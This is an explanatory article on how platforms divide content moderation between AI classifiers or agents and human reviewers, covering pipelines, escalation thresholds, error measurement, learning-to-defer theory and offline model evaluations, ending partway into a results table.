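# How content moderation is divided between AI agents and human reviewers

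## What a moderation pipeline does and where people enter it

Content moderation means finding and acting on posts that break a platform's written rules, which are called its policy. Both software and staff apply the policy, but on the largest platforms software now handles most of this work. TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the European Union in the first half of 2026, and Social Media Today reported that software made 94.1% of those removals without human review.

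The pipeline uses two kinds of software. A classifier returns a score for a fixed category, such as nudity or spam. A moderation agent is a language model, or a vision-language model, which takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. The agent gathers evidence about a post, applies the policy and returns a decision, sometimes calling other tools. Routine cases are posts that the pipeline decides without a person. Escalation means passing a case from the model to a human reviewer. It is the most visible point at which people enter the pipeline, but they also enter earlier and later.

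### How the present arrangement came about

When Facebook first published figures on hate speech, its software had detected only 23.6% of the posts it removed, and people had found most of the rest. By October 2021, Facebook (2021) put the software's share above 97%. The people who judged posts were often contractors. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, paid firms such as Accenture to supply them, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). TikTok first introduced automatic removals in places where it needed extra safety support because of the COVID-19 pandemic. TikTok (2021) said these removals would free moderators to work on bullying, misinformation and hateful behaviour, where context matters more.

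The classifiers of this period each served a single purpose. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, ended up with more than 1,000 models, each tied to a particular policy. Changing a policy meant retraining, and the models gave human reviewers only a score, with no reason for the flag. Sites that could not build their own classifiers could use Google's Perspective API, a service for flagging toxic comments that was released in 2017 and open to anyone. By 2021 it was handling about 500 million requests a day, OODA Loop reported.

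From 2023, platforms could give a model the policy itself as text. OpenAI described using GPT-4 this way that year, and Meta's Llama Guard models let an administrator add a rule through the prompt without retraining the model. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) survey this change in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* and consider it fundamental, since such a model can also explain why a post breaks a rule. They also report that the same model may rate an implicitly abusive sentence as harmful under one prompt wording and neutral under another, a weakness that single-purpose classifiers did not have.

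Vision-language models reached production on video platforms by 2025. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presented TikTok's system as one of the first successful uses of such models in large-scale moderation, and a year later Yang and colleagues reported that one vision-language model had replaced ByteDance's thousand or so classifiers. It is less clear how far the older tools have been phased out. In an April 2026 filing to California's attorney general, TikTok still said it was "starting to use" large language models, and listed them after keyword lists, image models and audio matching. Meta announced a move towards AI-first enforcement in March 2026.

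Perspective API is closing as these models spread. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will stay active until December 31, 2026. Jigsaw attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and falling demand for a standalone tool. It offers no direct help with migration.

### One video from upload to audit

The filing just mentioned, TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), gives an unusually complete account of the route a video takes. It is the company's own description and contains no thresholds or error rates, but engineering papers and other companies' pages describe much of how each step works.

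When a user uploads a short video, software first compares it with known illegal material, especially child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It computes a hash, a digital fingerprint of the file, and searches a database for the same hash or a close one. Nobody needs to look at the file for this (Tech Coalition, *Understanding CSAM detection*). TikTok gets its hash lists from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and the Internet Watch Foundation. The lists are still growing. One project has hashed more than 784,000 videos for matching across companies, 435,000 of them in 2025 (Tech Coalition, *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM*).

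People have shaped the result before the video arrives. According to Jasper (2022), in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, Google staff independently review every purported hash before it enters the detection system. About 90% of the imagery Google was then reporting matched known material. Hashes cannot find new material, so Google uses a classifier for that, and trained specialists confirm each new image it flags before Google reports it to NCMEC. Google supplies both tools to other companies. Its *Tools for partners* describes a workflow in which the classifier gives each file a priority and the partner's reviewers start with the most urgent.

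A video that matches nothing goes on to classifiers that need little computing power. TikTok's analyze keywords, images, titles, descriptions and audio. Such classifiers are often the first stage of a cascade, in which a small model screens everything and a larger one processes only what the first passes on. The first stage that Wang and colleagues built holds a bank of "seed" videos, which are known examples of high-risk content, and passes on new uploads that resemble one of them. It filtered out 97.5% of traffic, and the two stages together needed only 1.5% of the computing that the large model would have used on every upload. However, most videos never reach the better model, so a violation unlike any seed can be missed, a risk that Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

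If the video looks suspicious, the moderation agent examines it. Its input varies. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of when models should escalate, includes a prompt template with slots for the video or a set of key frames, the thumbnail, the transcript and the accompanying text, and the template requires the model to review each. In TikTok's cascade, the model answers with a single token, yes or no, and the software converts the raw scores of the two possible answers, *y* and *n*, into a probability of violation, e^*y* / (e^*y* + e^*n*). ByteDance's later model writes "Approve" or "Violation" and names the policy. A companion model first retrieves the three most similar cases from a store of about 100,000 past violations, so that the later model judges the new video alongside decisions that human moderators have already made.

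The next step depends on this probability. In a calibrated model, stated confidence matches how often the model is right, so about nine in ten decisions made with 90% confidence should be correct. The platform sets an escalation threshold and sends cases that score below it to a person. TikTok describes three outcomes. Videos with no apparent violation become available. The system automatically removes videos when confidence in a violation is high, chiefly in clear-cut areas such as nudity and youth safety. Other suspicious videos go to the safety teams.

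A reviewer then watches the video in context, with software marking the frames that may contain a prohibited item. If the reviewer finds no violation, TikTok posts the video, which implies that at least some uploads stay hidden until a reviewer clears them. Reviewers also see videos after publication. Users may report them, and TikTok's systems may send videos with high view counts for review even if nothing flagged them at upload.

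Besides removing a video, TikTok can restrict it by age or keep it out of the recommendation feed. A violation also adds a strike to the account for 90 days. Enough strikes within one policy or feature, or a single severe violation, can lead to a permanent ban. The user receives a notice with the reason and can appeal to human moderators. In the European Union, a user who loses the appeal can turn to an outside dispute body. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies had reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. This figure doesn't measure the platforms' general error rate, because users choose which decisions to dispute.

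Long after the case has closed, the video may be included in a quality audit, which is a second review of a sample of decisions. According to Meta's *Precision*, staff sample Facebook and Instagram posts that the company acted against and label each one again. Two people may label the same post, and a third decides if they disagree.

### Deciding, training and checking

Companies like to say that such a system keeps a "human in the loop". The phrase covers three different jobs, which Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) helpfully lists apart: people train the models, monitor how well they perform, and make the most complex and high-impact decisions. (They also write the policy.)

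Deciding a case means choosing what happens to one post or account, usually while a user waits. Trainers instead supply labels, explanations or policy edits that improve the model's later decisions. For example, ByteDance's annotators corrected factual errors in video captions written by GPT-4o, added missing details and linked each violating video to a named policy, but their work led to no action against the uploaders.

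Pinterest uses a model to label a daily sample of content so that it can estimate how much violating material people see. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how people check that model. Before launch, the model must meet a minimum standard on a reference set of cases whose answers the company's policy experts have settled. After launch, human reviewers also review a random part of each day's sample, and the reference set is refreshed from time to time in case the content, the policy or the model has changed.

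A single review decision can serve more than one of these purposes. TikTok feeds moderators' decisions back into its models, so a reviewer who decides a case may also be training the system. But the purposes require different samples of posts. Escalated posts are mostly ones the model was unsure about, so decisions on them reveal little about the mistakes it makes with confidence. An audit has to sample the model's confident decisions too. It also needs labels from outside the training process, because if the same reviewers' labels are used to train and test the model, errors from a shared misreading of the policy will be counted as correct.

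The figure of 94.1% for TikTok in the EU counts removals in which no person decided the individual case. It does not measure how many people train and audit the system, which could be a large staff or hardly anyone.

### Three senses of "hard"

A case can be hard because the model is uncertain, because people disagree about the answer, or because a mistake would have serious consequences. Often a case is hard in one of these ways but not another, so the common description of machines taking the easy cases and people the hard ones is ambiguous.

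Whether a case is uncertain depends on the model. A muffled soundtrack or an unfamiliar slang word may leave the model with a score near the middle, even when a reviewer who speaks the language can judge the video immediately. A better model or transcript may make the same video a routine case.

Contested cases are harder to resolve, because competent people who know the policy still disagree about them. Kath and colleagues cite Hartvigsen (2022), whose annotators reached only moderate agreement on whether implicitly toxic statements were harmful, and Yao (2024), who found that readers' psychological traits affected which messages they judged harmful. Sending such a post to one reviewer yields one of several defensible answers, and anyone who later reads the label may not know that other reviewers would disagree.

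A consequential case is one where an error could do serious harm, however obvious the answer may seem. At Meta, only people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and the decision to inform law enforcement. Google's reviewers help confirm matches with known abuse images, even though these are about as certain as moderation gets, because a wrong report could bring an innocent person to the attention of the police. TikTok's extra review of popular videos also belongs here, since a mistake reaches more people when a video has more views, even though its content is no more ambiguous.

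Escalating posts when the model's confidence is low catches uncertain cases but can miss contested and consequential ones. A model may be very confident about a contested post, for example because its training data recorded only the majority's view. To find contested cases, a platform needs several people's judgements of the same post, or a model trained to predict their disagreement. For consequential cases, it can write a rule such as "no permanent ban without a person". Kath and colleagues describe an approach that separates easy cases from hard ones and treats disputed values, cultural context and ambiguous intent as hard. This is a reasonable way to ration reviewers' time, but it doesn't show whether a given post needs better evidence or more opinions.

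### Counting the errors

A pipeline can err by acting against a post that the policy allows (a false removal) or by leaving up a post that breaks the policy (a missed violation). Recall is the share of violating posts that the system catches. Precision is the share of its flags, or of its enforcement actions, that are correct.

A hypothetical platform receives 10 million posts a day, of which 1% break its policy. Its model catches 90% of the posts that break the policy (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.5% of the allowed posts (its false-positive rate).

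| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the policy | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Allowed | 49,500 | 9,850,500 | 9,900,000 |
| Total | 139,500 | 9,860,500 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is 90,000 divided by 139,500, or about 65%. The model wrongly flags only 0.5% of allowed posts, but allowed posts outnumber violations by 99 to one, so more than a third of its flags are wrong. Precision is even lower when violations are rarer. If only 0.1% of posts broke the policy, the same model would produce 9,000 correct flags and 49,950 wrong ones, a precision of about 15%. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because the model in the table is right about 99.4% of posts and a system that never flagged anything would be right about 99%.

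A wrong flag leads to a false removal only if the platform acts on it. If the platform automatically removed every flagged post, it would take down 49,500 allowed posts a day. If people reviewed every flag first, they would have 139,500 cases a day and could keep most of the allowed posts up, but the reviews would take their time and delay decisions. Much of the argument over escalation thresholds is about what share of flags people should review before a post is removed.

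For comparison, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average enforcement precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. This means roughly one enforcement action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. The false-positive rate in the example would have to drop from 0.5% to about 0.09% to reach 91% precision with recall unchanged.

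Published error rates are hard to compare because companies divide by different totals. The 49,500 wrong flags in the example are 0.5% of allowed posts but 35% of all flags. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced in a quarter. That sounds far better than a precision of 91%, but both can be true. The 5% "false positive rate for automated removals" that TikTok gave in 2021 appears to be a share of removals, so it would correspond to a precision of 95% and isn't comparable to the 0.5% in the example. ByteDance's engineers call missed violations "leakage" and false removals "overkill". In their simulations, overkill fell from 35.4% to 22.3%, which is plausible as a share of enforcement actions but hardly as a share of all allowed videos.

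Recall is harder to measure than precision because the missed violations are among posts that nobody flagged. In the example, they make up about one in a thousand of those posts, so a reviewer who checked 1,000 at random would expect to find only one. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023), a paper on reporting under the EU's law on online platforms, therefore proposes stratified sampling, which divides posts into groups and samples each at its own rate. Pinterest similarly samples risky and widely seen content more heavily, then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. With the same labelling budget, this sampling raised the share of violations in its samples by a factor of 6 to 11.4 across three policy areas.

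Pinterest uses this method to estimate prevalence, the share of all views that went to violating content. Meta publishes the same measure, as does YouTube, which calls it Violative View Rate. Suppose that the 10 million posts in the example attract a billion views, that flagged posts come down before anyone sees them, and that the 10,000 missed violations get 50 views each. Prevalence is then 0.05%. If one of the missed violations gets a million views instead, prevalence triples to about 0.15%, even though the number of missed violations is the same. Facebook (2019) gave the time that review takes as one reason people see harmful posts, so a slow queue raises prevalence even when every decision in it is correct.

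On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity was 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and that of violent and graphic content was 0.20% to 0.21%. These figures depend on labels assigned by people, so they can change when labelling practices change. On Instagram, for example, the prevalence of nudity appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed this to better reviewer training and changed review workflows, which had affected how staff labelled the samples.

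## Theory: when a machine should pass a case to a person

In theory, a platform should pass a case to a person when the expected harm from the model's mistakes is greater than the cost of the review plus the expected harm from the reviewer's own mistakes.

### The basic rule

Suppose that a model is right about a post with probability *p* and that a wrong decision costs *c*. If the model decides, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*. A review costs *r*, and the reviewer is wrong with probability *h*, so the expected cost of escalating is *r* + *hc*. The platform should escalate when

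(1 − *p*)*c* > *r* + *hc*

Dividing both sides by *c* gives a cut-off for the model's chance of error:

1 − *p* > *h* + *r*/*c*

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's papers on pattern recognition from 1957 and 1970. A machine that reads characters, for example, can refuse to classify an unclear one. Researchers call this the reject option. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the 1970 paper with the version based on penalties. In that version, every refusal has the same penalty, and the machine refuses when its chance of error is higher than that penalty divided by the penalty for an error. The rule above splits Chow's refusal penalty into the cost of a review and the reviewer's mistakes.

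If an error costs $2, a review costs $0.40 and the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, the cut-off is 0.05 + 0.40/2, or 25%, so the platform should escalate whenever the model is less than 75% confident. If an error costs $200, the cut-off falls to 5.2%. It can never fall below 5%, however serious the error, because below that point the reviewer would make more mistakes than the model. A platform that wants people to improve on the model in such cases needs more accurate reviewers, such as specialists. If an error costs less than about $0.89, the cut-off is above 50%. Nothing should then go to a person, because a calibrated model choosing the likelier of two answers is never more than 50% likely to be wrong.

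The rule becomes more realistic when the two kinds of error have different costs. If a missed violation costs $8 and a false removal costs $2, with the same reviewer as before, review is the cheapest choice when the probability of a violation is between about 6.5% and 65%. Below that range the platform should leave the post up, and above it the platform should remove the post automatically. If both errors cost $2, the range is 25% to 75%. Raising the cost of a missed violation therefore lowers both limits, and reviewers see many posts that are probably fine.

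Two thresholds of this kind would produce the three outcomes TikTok describes. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a similar arrangement.

### What the rule assumes

The rule needs calibrated scores. Suppose a model is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. If an error costs $2 and a review costs $0.50, the rule automates these cases because the reported 10% chance of error is below the 25% cut-off. The real chance is 30%, so each automated decision costs $0.60 on average, more than a review. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

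A platform can also correct the scores. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) compared several corrections on guard models, which screen chatbot conversations. Most models did best on users' prompts with a correction that estimates the model's bias from a nearly empty input, but rescaling the scores by a single factor helped more on chatbots' responses, so the right correction may depend on the kind of text. Another option is to train a separate predictor of the model's errors, as *LLM Performance Predictors* does.

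The costs are harder to estimate than the probabilities. A reviewer's wages are easy to count, but no market sets a price on wrongly removing a political post or leaving a threat up. A platform's choice of threshold still implies a price for these errors. With the review cost and reviewer described above, a 25% cut-off implies that an error costs $2.

The rule also assumes that the reviewer's error rate is the same for every case, which is least plausible for contested posts. Suppose a single reviewer departs from the experts' agreed answer on 30% of them. With a $2 error the cut-off is 50%, so escalating is never worthwhile. With a $200 error it is 30.2%. A majority vote of three reviewers whose mistakes are independent would be wrong 21.6% of the time and cost $1.20, which lowers the cut-off for the $200 error to 22.2%. A panel can therefore be worth paying for in a serious contested case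 even when a single reviewer isn't. If even the experts don't agree on an answer, *h* has no clear meaning and the rule can't determine whether to escalate.

### When there are more cases than reviewers

Even with the right threshold, a platform may have too few reviewers. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers at Facebook in 2023, or about four million posts per reviewer each month.

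Suppose 20,000 cases pass the threshold in a day and reviewers can handle 8,000. The platform should rank the cases by the loss a review would avoid, which is (1 − *p* − *h*)*c*. If some reviews take longer, it should divide that loss by the review time. The three hypothetical posts below all pass the threshold if the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time and costs $0.40 a minute.

| Post | Model's chance of error | Cost of an error | Loss avoided | Review time | Loss avoided per minute |
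|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline insult | 45% | $2 | $0.80 | 1 minute | $0.80 |
| Fast-spreading video | 15% | $40 | $4.00 | 4 minutes | $1.00 |
| Possible threat of violence | 8% | $200 | $6.00 | 2 minutes | $3.00 |

The possible threat should go first, even though the model is most confident about it. A queue sorted by uncertainty alone would put these posts in the opposite order.

The shortage in effect raises the price of a review. If every review takes a minute and reviewing the 8,000th case on the list avoids a loss of $0.60, the platform is acting as though a review cost $0.60. The cut-off for a $2 error then rises from 25% to 35%. It would fall again on a quiet day, so a fixed cut-off will be too low at some hours and too high at others.

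The loss a review prevents also depends on when it happens. Suppose a harmful video will get 10,000 more views if it stays up, 6,000 of them in the next hour. A review now can prevent all 10,000, but a review in an hour can prevent only 4,000. An old video that has already had nearly all its views can wait. If the platform hides posts until someone reviews them, delay instead hurts users whose posts break no rules.

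*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator of Facebook's review queues and a measure of this kind, built by the company's engineers. The measure is the "review value" of each job, meaning the bad experiences that a review prevents relative to the effort it takes. A simple version depends on predicted views, severity and review time. Meta similarly says publicly that a post's place in the queue depends on its severity, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Ranking posts by how likely they are to break the rules helps to find violations that are still up, but it does little for allowed posts that the software has already removed, because the likelihood of a violation is different from the likelihood that the model is wrong. According to Lykouris and Weng's summary of the Facebook system, however, a borderline post that a classifier has removed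 may still join the queue.

The standard rule in queueing theory is to serve first the jobs for which waiting does the most harm relative to the time they take. Makhijani and colleagues explain that the assumptions behind this rule fail at Facebook because arrivals and staffing change over time, there may not be enough reviewers, and the system doesn't know how severe a post is until someone has reviewed it. The company therefore simulates changes before making them. In one example, a team in Texas with 1,660 reviewer hours available takes over an extra queue. Its workload rises by about 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, which raises utilisation from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time to a decision rises about sevenfold, from 189 seconds (about three minutes) to 1,343 seconds (about 22 minutes). When reviewers are this busy, escalating one more case also delays every case behind it.

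### Learning what the reviewer is good at

A model may be unsure about a post in a dialect that the available reviewer doesn't speak. The reviewer could be less accurate than the model, in which case escalating the post would make the decision worse. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) makes the same point with a medical example. A model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment should still make the diagnosis if the doctor is worse at it.

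Madras and colleagues call their solution learning to defer. It trains the model and the hand-off rule together, using examples that include both the correct answer and the person's decision. The loss counts the model's error on cases the model keeps and the person's error on cases it passes on, and training minimises the total. Madras and colleagues prove that the reject option is the special case in which the person's loss is the same on every example. In learning to defer, *h* in the basic rule therefore varies with the post. A reviewer who is biased against some group should receive fewer cases about that group, provided that the model is less biased.

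Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the ideal hand-off when reviews are free: defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. Adding a charge for each review leads back to the basic rule. They also found a practical way to train such a system. The network has one output for each possible label and an extra output for "defer". For a post whose correct label is *y* and which the reviewer labelled *m*, the training loss is

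−log *s*(*y*) − [*m* = *y*] log *s*(defer)

Here *s* is the share that the network gives to each output, with all shares adding up to one, and [*m* = *y*] is 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 otherwise. Raising the share of the correct label always lowers the loss, but raising the share of "defer" lowers it only on posts that the reviewer got right. At the minimum of this loss, "defer" has a larger share than any label exactly when the reviewer is more likely to be right than the model.

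Training both parts together matters most when the model is small or data are scarce. If reviewers reliably recognise satire, a small model doesn't have to learn to recognise it and can fit the remaining posts better. On artificial data with simple linear models, Mozannar and Sontag's method was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than training the model separately and then comparing its confidence with the reviewer's.

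The gain from joint training was much smaller in the hate speech test, which used 24,783 tweets and simulated reviewers whose accuracy depended on whether a tweet was in African-American English. One simulated reviewer knew the correct label 75% of the time for these tweets and 90% for others, and otherwise guessed. The classifier alone was about 89.5% accurate. Passing some cases to a simulated reviewer raised accuracy to 92.4% when the system chose them by comparing confidence scores, and to 92.9% with joint training.

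The same experiment showed that a system with a fair reviewer can still be unfair. The classifier's rate of wrongly flagging tweets was 22.6 percentage points higher for African-American English than for other tweets. The gap was 3 points for a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups. Combining the two by comparing their confidence scores widened the gap to 44.9 points, and joint training did not reduce it significantly. A platform therefore has to measure false removals for each group after the hand-off, because it can't infer them from separate tests of the model and the reviewers.

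*AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that divide decisions between people and models, uses content moderation to explain learning to defer. The method is hard to apply in practice because it needs both reviewers' decisions and trustworthy answers for the same posts, and a large platform has thousands of reviewers who come and go. Madras and colleagues suggest training on decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. Later research deals with several experts. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) covers limits on consulting them, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers changes in who is available. The training methods are also still changing. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that training with earlier loss functions for several experts is not guaranteed to find an error-free division of work, even when the chosen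 kind of model allows one.

### Errors that nobody labels

All these methods learn from human decisions, but only escalated posts are reviewed by people. Confident mistakes that aren't escalated therefore never get corrected in the training data. For example, if a harmless word becomes a slur, the model may still be confident that posts containing it are allowed, so none of them goes to a reviewer. The next training set then has no corrected labels for these posts, and the new model is just as confident as the old one. Its measured accuracy may even improve, because accuracy is measured only on the cases that people reviewed. Researchers call this problem selective sampling or selective labels.

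User reports and appeals reveal some of these errors, but only when somebody notices and complains. Facebook acknowledged in 2019 that people sometimes see harmful content mainly because nobody detected or reported it. Reports are also an inefficient source of training data. Meta says that when its reviewers spent most of their time on reports, many of their decisions did little to improve its technology.

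The basic rule counts only a review's benefit to the current decision, not the value of its label for training, so it undervalues reviews of unfamiliar posts. *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) describes the problem as a choice between exploitation (avoiding unnecessary reviews) and exploration (gathering feedback on uncertain content).

Lykouris and Weng combine uncertainty, queue delay and selective labels in one mathematical model. In each period a post may arrive, and the system decides whether to leave it up, whether to put it in the review queue and which waiting post a reviewer should see next. Each post's type is known, but only a review shows whether that particular post is harmful.

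They first assume that the system knows how harm is distributed within each type. Their algorithm admits a post to the queue when

*β* × *L* × *T* ≥ *Q*

where *L* is the expected loss per period if no person reviews the post, *T* is the number of periods for which people will view it, *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and *β* sets the weight of the two sides. If *β* is 0.1, *L* is 0.5 and *T* is 100, the left side is 5, so the system admits another post as long as no more than five are waiting. The threshold therefore rises and falls with the queue. It also reflects how much posts of the same type differ. A type that is harmless on average but occasionally very harmful may deserve more reviews than a type whose posts are all close to the line.

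Lykouris and Weng compare policies by their regret, which is the average loss beyond that of an idealised system with the same review capacity. Regret can grow in proportion to the posts' lifetime if the model decides everything or if every post goes to a person. In their example of the latter, one post arrives in each period and the reviewer finishes one every two periods on average, so the queue grows without end and most posts have stopped attracting views before anyone reviews them. The regret of their new algorithm grows at most with the square root of the lifetime, so if posts stay relevant 100 times as long, this bound rises only tenfold. They prove that no fixed deterministic policy can improve on square-root growth in every setting.

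When the system has to learn how harmful each type of content is, a common approach is to be optimistic, valuing a review of a little-known type at the most it could plausibly be worth. Lykouris and Weng give an example where this fails. Half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but text posts stay relevant for much longer, and many are already waiting when the first videos arrive. Even on the most optimistic estimate, reviewing a video is worth less than reviewing a text post, so the text queue is always longer and reviewers always work on it. With high probability, they never see a video. Without any labels for videos, the system estimates their average harm as zero and leaves them all up. The example is artificial, but Lykouris and Weng report that Meta has deployed a system with a similar optimistic rule.

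The proposed remedy is a separate queue for posts whose labels would help the system learn. A post can enter it when the system can't yet tell whether that type of post is harmful on average. The queue holds only one post at a time, and reviewers take that post before any other. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, reviewers checked no videos under the optimistic system, while the system with the extra queue soon learned that most videos were harmful. The queue adds few reviews, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of time.

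This remedy still depends on the system detecting its own uncertainty. Lykouris and Weng assume that the harmfulness of each type stays the same, so the system stops collecting labels for a type once it has enough. The word that became a slur would belong to a type that already had enough labels. Some reviews therefore have to be random, with every post having a known chance of selection whatever its score. Most of these reviews will confirm the model's decision, and under the basic rule they wouldn't be worth the money. But they can reveal errors that neither the model nor users have flagged, and they give an unbiased estimate of how common such errors are.

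Lykouris and Weng also assume that reviewers are always right, which sets *h* to zero. Mozannar and Sontag allow for reviewers' mistakes but do not model a queue. A platform that applied either theory unchanged would ignore either reviewers' mistakes or the queue, both of which matter in practice.

### Choosing actions for a whole platform

The theories above treat a decision as right or wrong for one post, but decisions also affect how users behave later. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) simulated a platform with 10,000 users over 100 time steps and compared six moderation strategies on the same initial users. The most flexible strategies could do nothing, warn the user, demote the post, remove it or ban the user. Two of the six were feedback controllers, which compare harmfulness, activity and engagement with target values at each step and adjust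 their actions. Under stable conditions, the better controller had a total loss of 0.061 (lower is better), against 0.315 for matching each action to the severity of the post. During a surge of harmful posts, the figures were 0.649 and 1.241. Removing every post above a fixed level of harmfulness did worse under stable conditions (0.645) than not moderating at all (0.462), because it reduced activity and engagement. That ranking depends on giving all three targets equal weight, and the simulation assumes that each action's effects on users are permanent. The simulation also doesn't account for reviewers' time, so its results can help decide which action to take but not whether a person or a model should choose it.

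## Offline tests: how well language and vision models judge content in context

The basic rule for escalation depends on how often the model and the reviewer are wrong. Researchers usually estimate these error rates offline. They collect a fixed set of posts, agree on the correct answers, run the models and count the matches. Many tests report an F1 score, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*):

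F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A perfect model scores 1. A model with perfect precision that catches only 10% of violations scores 0.18, so a good F1 requires both.

### How an agent reads a video

Before a model can judge a video, software has to convert it into a form the model accepts. Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, describe how they did this at Zefr, a company that sells tools for keeping advertisements away from unsuitable videos. They downloaded each video with its title, description and thumbnail, and kept the first 60 seconds. Sampling one frame per second produced many near-identical images, so they used a program that detects cuts between shots and kept distinct key frames. Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, transcribed the soundtrack. GPT-4o and Llama received the key frames, transcript and text, while Gemini could process the video file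 directly.

Captions and signs inside a picture may need to be turned into text separately, by optical character recognition (OCR). *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a system from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that uses both OCR and speech recognition. A model then copies about six to eight suspicious sentences or fragments word for word and adds a short summary. The original wording matters because a summary can leave out the phrase that breaks the rule. In a test on 2,000 posts, excerpts with a summary raised precision and recall by about 13 percentage points over summaries alone.

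Offline tests often leave out information about the account that posted the content. Zefr's models received no information about who had posted the video or what else that person had posted. Platforms have this information, and it can change the answer, because the same insult may be a joke between friends or part of a harassment campaign.

Zefr prompted the model to act as an expert moderator, consider the pictures, sound and text, work step by step, and answer only yes or no. Each question was narrow, such as "does the video feature alcohol?" Software then combined the answers with simple logic, so a yes to any question about drugs, alcohol or tobacco made the video positive for that category. Narrow questions are easy to check, and a change in policy may affect only one of them. But the mistakes add up across questions. If a category has ten questions and the model wrongly answers yes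 to each one 1% of the time, the system will flag almost 10% of harmless videos, assuming the mistakes are independent.

### Supplying the policy

A traditional classifier is trained on thousands of labelled posts, without being given the policy that the labellers followed. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that instead takes the policy and the post as separate inputs and returns a decision with its reasoning. Anyone can download the model and run it with their own policy. A gaming forum, for example, could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating. OpenAI trained an earlier internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it when its decisions matched those of human experts.

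OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models applied several policies to each text and had to get all of them right. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b did so for 46.3% of texts, gpt-5-thinking for 43.2% and Safety Reasoner for 52.2%. The strict scoring partly explains why these scores look poor. For example, a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown.

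OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than this approach, and that reasoning through a policy takes too much time and computing power to use on every post. The company therefore puts small classifiers in front of its reasoning model, an arrangement like the cascades that video platforms use. The model reads only text, so it needs a transcript or description to judge a video.

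Past decisions can replace a written policy. CaseLaw keeps a library of 40,000 labelled posts and retrieves the 16 that most resemble a new one. Each retrieved post has its own similarity threshold and counts as one vote for its label if the new post meets that threshold. If the new post meets none of the thresholds, it goes to a person. Escalation therefore depends on whether the platform has already decided a similar case, rather than on low confidence.

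### Letting the model call tools

An agent can also choose what further evidence to gather. In *Tool-MCoT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a small Google model three tools for reading text in an image, describing the image and detecting objects in it. A larger model used the tools' output to write sample explanations, and the small model was trained on those that had led to the correct answer.

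In one version, the small model always received the output of all three tools. In the other, it learned to skip them for posts it could judge correctly without help. For the rest, it learned to always request a description, read any text on the image, and run the object detector if the picture was crowded. On a set of tweets with images, using every tool gave an F1 of 0.677 and took 1.67 seconds per post. Selective use gave 0.651 and took 0.86 seconds, with the text reader running on only 20% of posts. Most of the improvement over the untrained model's 0.458 came from training, since ordinary fine-tuning without the sample explanations reached 0.625. The test covered images with text but not video, where each tool call would take longer.

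These explanations are useful to reviewers, but they can be wrong even when the decision is right. In an example that Zhang and colleagues present as a success, the model correctly flagged a meme about "doing o's with the smoke" over a picture of a Nazi crematorium, but its explanation described the phrase as a euphemism for urination. The phrase more plausibly refers to blowing smoke rings. OpenAI also warns that its model's reasoning may contain invented content that does not reflect the policy it was given.

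### Zefr's comparison with professional reviewers

Zefr's study is one of the few that compare models with paid professionals on the same videos. It used 1,500 videos in about a dozen languages from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. About a third were in English. The videos covered three categories, with 500 in each: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Some advertisers avoid these categories, but a video can belong to one without breaking any platform's policy.

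| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost for 1,500 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
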